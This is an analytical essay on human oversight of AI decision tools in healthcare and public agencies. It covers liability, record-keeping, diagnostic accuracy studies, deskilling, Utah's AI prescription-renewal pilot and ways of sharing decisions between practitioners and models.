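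In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had participants read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain-bleed version, about 73 percent sided with the patient if AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had rejected its finding, compared with 50 percent if the AI had also missed it. Participants were more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI when they were told how often it raised false alarms.

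That last result is reasonable, because when most of a tool's flags are wrong, a jury that sees only the one flag a doctor wrongly rejected will get the wrong impression. A hospital could reduce this risk by recording the tool's error rates on its own patients. Real juries also hear expert witnesses, follow a judge's instructions and argue among themselves, so these percentages don't predict verdicts.

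Clinicians seem to expect to be blamed if a decision they make with AI support goes wrong. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025) reports interviews with 40 people at one English NHS trust, including 28 clinicians. The clinicians felt ultimately liable for patients' outcomes, but they relied on AI and wondered who would be liable if it malfunctioned. Participants wanted clearer rules and closer work with developers. Only six of the clinicians were doctors, while 17 were scientists or technicians, so the study provides little evidence of how doctors see the risk.

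### Can liability be shared?

One reply to Elish is to shift some liability to those who had more control. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so someone injured by defective software can claim compensation from its developer without proving negligence. The injured person still has to show that the software was defective and caused the injury, though a court can presume this in some cases where technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

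The directive would help most when a model fails in a way nobody should have to expect, such as by mixing up two patients' scans. It may do little for the patient with the broken ankle. A model that misses one fracture in 20 may be performing as its developer described, so a court might not consider it defective. If the doctor was also reasonably careful, the patient could be harmed without anybody being liable. Shared liability also provides compensation only after somebody has been harmed.

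### Do oversight rules make flawed tools look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people often can't do the oversight the policies require, and that these policies make flawed tools seem safe enough to use. An agency can answer doubts about a model's accuracy or fairness by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, without having to show that the official catches the model's mistakes.

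Evidence from several settings, including the experiments in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists, supports the first part of this argument. The second part is harder to test, because nobody knows which tools agencies would have rejected if they couldn't promise human oversight. The argument also doesn't justify removing the human, since Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud was wrong far more often when it ran without human involvement.

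Green proposes institutional review instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the algorithm's role in the decision and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could refuse to approve it. This moves the burden of proof to the agency, which has more power over the tool than the official who uses it. The review would also be slow, and a small agency might not be able to afford a study. Using evidence from elsewhere is cheaper but less reliable, since scores affected decisions quite differently in Colorado and Northampton County.

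An agency could get some of the proof more simply by adding wrong recommendations to a sample of closed or invented cases and counting how many its reviewers reject. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by projecting fake weapons onto X-ray images of luggage. If reviewers caught 20 of 50 wrong recommendations, the agency could no longer present human review as a sufficient safeguard against the model's errors, and it would know which kinds of error need another one. Staff would have to agree to the tests, and would probably check more carefully if they knew when one was happening.

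Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, also looks beyond the individual reviewer, arguing that good oversight depends on practitioners' relations with one another, with developers, and with the people affected. A confident AI output may discourage a practitioner from asking a colleague, so she loses a second opinion and a chance to learn. Banks doesn't test this theory, but it fits the Colorado teams, who discussed every case together. A reviewer who works through cases alone may meet the same legal standard with much less help.

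### What should an organisation record?

All of these inquiries depend on records. The ICO tells organisations to record how a human was involved in each decision, and Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role. A signature beside the word "approved" would not show how the human was involved or explain what the AI did. To reconstruct a decision, an outsider would need the following.

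| Record | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| The exact output and when the practitioner saw it | Whether it came before the decision, and how the screen presented it |
| The model's version, threshold and input data | Whether the software worked as intended or used wrong information, as in Allegheny County |
| The practitioner's own view before the output, if she gave one | Whether the output changed her mind |
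| Facts she used that the model lacked | What she added to the decision |
| The final decision, her reasons and her authority to change it | Who decided and why, including when she agreed with the model |
| The time available and the documents she opened | Whether a real review was possible |
| Targets, override rates and instructions to staff | Whether managers made disagreement difficult |
| Local test results, known faults and the name of whoever approved the tool | Whether the organisation had good grounds for relying on it |
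| Complaints, corrections and the eventual outcome | Whether anybody could challenge the decision and put it right |

For the patient with the broken ankle, the file might show that the software marked the X-ray as normal at 14:02 and that the doctor sent him home at 14:06. She had noted pain when she pressed on the bone, which is a reason to ask why she didn't order another scan. An investigator who saw only this evidence would probably blame the doctor. But the file might also show that the software had missed one in five fractures of that bone in the hospital's own tests, and that nobody had told her.

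Records have weaknesses. A practitioner can write a convincing reason after accepting an output without thought, and a document that was open for three minutes may not have been read. Detailed logs also let managers watch staff closely, which could add to the pressure not to disagree with the AI. Organisations may also delete logs too soon. The AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but some mistakes, such as missed cancers, may come to light much later.

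## Should practitioners keep the final decision when a model is more accurate?

Good records help establish who made a mistake, but they don't prevent mistakes. If a model makes fewer mistakes than the practitioner who can overrule it, leaving the final decision to her may harm more people than it protects.

Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 800 of 1,000 emergency patients, but a doctor has the final say. If her overrides correct 50 mistakes but replace 150 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, 100 fewer patients get the right diagnosis, and some patients may die as a result.

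Mistaken overrides can also be unfair. When a judge jails someone whom a more accurate algorithm would have released, the defendant suffers the harm of the judge's discretion. Two people with the same record may be treated differently because they had different judges. Practitioners' time is also scarce, and a doctor who spends an hour checking outputs that rarely need checking has an hour less for patients who need her.

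The argument for taking the final decision away from practitioners requires that the model be more accurate than they are and that their overrides do more harm than good. The first doesn't guarantee the second. In Everett's trial, doctors using GPT-4 scored about as well as GPT-4 alone, so giving them the final say did little harm. But most of the bail judges in Angelova's study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

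### Microsoft's diagnosis test

Evidence that models can be more accurate than practitioners has grown quickly. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its MAI-DxO system in *Science* and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The system simulates a panel of clinical experts, according to Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026).

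EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports how MAI-DxO and physicians performed on simulated cases. Each case began with a short description of a patient. MAI-DxO or a physician could then ask questions, order tests and revise the diagnosis as answers came back. On 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis 83 percent of the time. Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

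Having to gather the relevant facts is a harder test than answering an exam question that supplies them. A doctor or a model that never asks about a patient's travel may miss malaria, even if it knows a lot about the disease. The emergency cases also address the objection that editors choose journal cases partly because they are difficult.

But the simulation started from facts that somebody had already put into words. In a real emergency department, a patient may be confused or hide how much he drinks, and a doctor has to decide whether his abdomen feels unusually rigid. Isaac Kohane, editor-in-chief of the journal *NEJM AI*, says in *One Med-AI Won't Fit All* (about Digital Health, 2026) that AI can't recognise subtle cues in posture and body language.

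Microsoft also compared the system with individual physicians rather than teams of specialists. A general practitioner who can't identify a rare disease would normally refer the patient to someone who might, so a score of 36 percent doesn't mean hospitals misdiagnose the other 64 percent. The journal cases include no healthy patients, so the study couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who has none. It also didn't measure treatment, patients' health, or what happens when a doctor can overrule MAI-DxO.

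A study in *Science* from April 2026 came closer to practice by including real emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one case in which an OpenAI model used a patient's medical records to suggest, correctly, that lupus had inflamed the heart. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. Gustavo Carneiro, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objects to describing the results as better "emergency room decisions", because the task was to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis, not to manage a patient in real time.

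A correct final diagnosis can also hide weaker reasoning earlier on. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports a test of 21 models from 2025 on 29 standard cases. All got the final diagnosis right more than 90 percent of the time, but they did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses. Early in a visit, that list guides which dangerous conditions a doctor rules out first.

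Given these limits, 80 percent is not a reliable estimate of the accuracy a hospital would get. Still, MAI-DxO's lead of 33 percentage points on typical cases is too large for these limits to suggest that an ordinary doctor would do better with the same written facts. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The company has not given a start date.

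### Four reasons to keep the practitioner in charge

Greater accuracy weakens some arguments for the practitioner much more than others.

| Reason to leave her the decision | Evidence that would defeat it | Does it depend on the model's accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| She knows things the model doesn't | Her overrides fail to improve results even when she has extra information | Yes, if researchers measure accuracy on real cases |
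| She weighs aims other than the predicted outcome | A rule written in advance serves those aims as well as she does | No |
| Someone must answer to the person affected | People get reasons, a hearing and redress just as easily when she doesn't decide | Very little |
| Her skills must survive in case the system fails | Practitioners stay skilled without making routine decisions, or a reliable backup exists | Partly, because a better model fails less often but leaves her less practice |

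Microsoft's study barely tests the argument from extra information, since the doctors could learn only what was in the simulation. Giving a model better data, such as the full record and video of the examination, could weaken the argument. Practitioners can also supply extra information without making the final decision. For example, a nurse could enter "allergic to penicillin" and let the model choose the antibiotic. This works for facts that the designers thought to ask about, but less well for surprises, such as a patient who looks nervously at her husband before explaining a bruise. A practitioner who can act on such a cue has an advantage, provided she doesn't also act on many misleading ones.

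The argument from other aims would survive even a perfect prediction. Suppose a patient has a 20 percent chance of a serious disease, and treatment would help only if he has it. Treatment is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

where p is the chance of disease, B is the benefit of treating it, and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't have it. If the patient considers that harm a tenth as large as the benefit, he should accept treatment whenever p is above 9 percent. If he considers it half as large, p has to exceed 33 percent. Two patients with the same 20 percent risk should therefore choose differently, and a more accurate model can't settle the matter by refining the 20 percent.

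This is a reason to give the patient a say, with the doctor's help, rather than to trust the doctor's own preferences. It is weaker where people can agree on the aims beforehand, as when Kentucky's legislature wrote its preference for releasing defendants into a cut-off. Practitioners who apply their own values case by case may serve the public's aims less consistently than such a rule would.

Someone who loses custody of a child wants reasons, and the model's success with other families doesn't explain the decision in their case. But whoever explains a decision doesn't have to be the one who made it. A hospital could let software make routine decisions and appoint a doctor to explain them and reverse them on request, much as data protection law requires for some automated decisions. The weakness is that patients who are very ill, or who don't know they can object, won't ask for a reversal.

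Giving the practitioner the final decision doesn't guarantee that she will take real responsibility for it. In the essay *Chest auscultation*, Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026) point out that a doctor using a stethoscope with built-in AI may have seconds to judge a suggestion she can't understand, while remaining fully responsible for the result. They worry that she may give up that responsibility in practice and become merely an administrator of medical technology.

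### Do practitioners lose their skills?

Deskilling occurs when practitioners lose their own ability by relying on a tool. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected adenomas on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

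*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared only colonoscopies performed without the software, from the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
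| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured factors.

The main criticism is that nobody randomised the doctors or the patients. Once the software was available, doctors may have left it off for patients who seemed unlikely to have adenomas, which would lower the detection rate without any loss of skill. The season or the mix of patients could also have changed. A comparison with similar centres that hadn't introduced the software would have helped rule this out. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. The doctors may have forgotten how to spot adenomas, or got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, a habit they might lose quickly.

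*Augmentation or erosion?* updated its search on 20 August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured practitioners' unaided performance after they had used AI. The Polish result is therefore an early warning that nobody has yet confirmed or refuted.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't follow that hospitals should stop using the software. In two randomised trials, the software raised detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points. Taking the lower figure, and a loss of 6 points whenever the software is off, doctors would still find adenomas in more patients overall as long as they used it in at least 40 percent of examinations:

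0.40 × 9 = 0.60 × 6

This is only a rough guide, because the trials and the Polish study involved different doctors, and the gain from the software might shrink as doctors' skills declined. It also doesn't account for a long system failure, when every patient would depend on the doctor alone.

The Polish doctors also kept the final decision. If they lost skill, having authority over the software did not prevent it. Practice without the software might, and a hospital could schedule it whether doctors or the software made the routine decisions. Deskilling is therefore a good argument for regular unaided practice but a weak one for requiring a doctor to sign off on every case.

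New practitioners may need more than this, because they can't maintain a skill they never learned. Melbye and colleagues suggest that learners interpret heart and lung sounds themselves and then compare their answers with the machine's, which is plausible, but they don't test it. They also note that doctors' listening skills were declining before AI stethoscopes existed, as hospitals turned to imaging. Doctors have already let some skills fade when a better method arrived. The skills worth protecting are those somebody will need when the better method isn't available, such as recognising a collapsed lung in a patient who is struggling to breathe.

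### Letting a model act on narrow tasks

Regulators can also let a model decide only where the task is narrow and mistakes are easy to reverse. The US Food and Drug Administration took this approach in 2018, when it authorised software that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and decides by itself whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the 900-person trial behind the authorisation, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent, with no specialist checking the images at the point of care.

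If 100 of 1,000 people with diabetes have the eye disease, software this accurate would miss about 13 of them and send about 84 people without it for an unnecessary examination. These examinations take time and cause worry. The missed cases are more serious, but a later screening may still find them before they damage the patient's sight. The same accuracy would be unacceptable in a system that decided whether to remove an eye.

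Utah went further in January 2026, when it launched a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The pilot excludes high-risk medicines, and the system must check for reasons a patient should not take a drug and pass uncertain cases to a clinician, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). Renewals last 30, 60 or 90 days and are limited to drugs a licensed practitioner has already prescribed.

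In Doctronic's Utah pilot, physicians have to review the AI's output for the first 250 patients, so results from the first five months show how often doctors agreed with the system, not what happens when it acts alone. TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent to a physician. Doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

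For every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 72 renewals, and doctors disagreed with six or seven of them. Without review, those six or seven patients would have received their medicine anyway. Some disagreements may have been minor, such as a doctor wanting a recent blood test first, but one wrong dose could be serious. It would help to know how often two doctors disagree about the same renewals, because if they disagree as often, the AI may be no worse than a colleague.

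The reviewers worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in a good result, and the sample was small. They were also checking an existing recommendation, which may have made them more likely to agree than if they had decided first. Utah has started an independent review.

Another objection is that the system may lack important medical information. A patient may not remember that a recent blood test showed failing kidneys, which could make a usual dose dangerous. Utah considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record for its pilot, weighing the advantages of access against the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). That comparison is sensible, because requiring an online doctor's signature adds little protection if she would approve the same request without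 seeing the blood test. Access to the record could help both her and the AI.

In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, state senator Kirk Cullimore, who supports the pilot, says it follows the principle of "doctor, not device" and that automation will support human judgement. This describes the phase in which doctors review every renewal, but fits poorly with the planned phase in which they won't.

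Utah hopes fewer patients will run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment. The agreement rate can't measure this, so the state would have to compare how often patients miss doses, need emergency care or suffer side effects with and without the pilot. A system that makes a few more mistakes than a doctor could still leave patients healthier if the alternative is often no renewal at all.

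### Calling in a person only for disagreements

Another compromise is to have a person settle only the cases where the practitioner and the model disagree. The practitioner still has to judge every case, because otherwise nobody would know where they disagree. If she also settles the disagreements, she keeps the final decision in full. She gives up part of it only if someone else settles them, as in the procedure that Berger and colleagues tested, where a second practitioner acted as tiebreaker.

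A hospital could save practitioners' time by comparing two models instead and calling in a doctor when their answers differ. How well this works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is right in 90 percent of cases and there are two possible answers.

| | Models make mistakes independently | Models share most of their mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where they disagree, which a doctor reviews | 18% | 4% |
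| Cases where both are wrong, which nobody reviews | 1% | 8% |

When the models share mistakes, eight times as many errors would reach patients unseen. The doctor would have much less to review, and the hospital might take this as a sign that the models are reliable. Models trained on similar data could easily share mistakes, so the hospital would also need doctors to check a random sample of the cases where the models agree.

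### Letting practitioners earn the right to override

If a minority of judges do improve on an algorithm, an agency could let only those judges override it. When there are two possible answers, a practitioner's overrides improve on the model only if she is right in more than half of them, which is hard to prove for one person. An agency would typically need about 200 overrides with known outcomes to distinguish someone who is right 60 percent of the time from someone who is right 50 percent of the time. A practitioner who overrides the model 20 times a year would take ten years to make that many, and the agency would probably have changed the model by then.

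Some practitioners would also pass a test of overriding skill by luck. Among 100 judges with no such skill, two or three would be expected to pass at the usual standard of statistical significance. In bail, the selective labels problem would also prevent an agency from simply counting correct overrides. Practitioners who wanted to protect their records might override only in obvious cases, leaving the model's less obvious mistakes uncorrected.

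Tests with planted errors, like those suggested earlier for reviewers, would give an agency evidence faster. Practitioners who did well could receive full authority, while those who did badly would need a second opinion before overriding the model. New staff would need supervised cases to build a record. The agency would also have to let anyone, regardless of their record, stop an action that seemed immediately dangerous, such as the software doubling a patient's dose.
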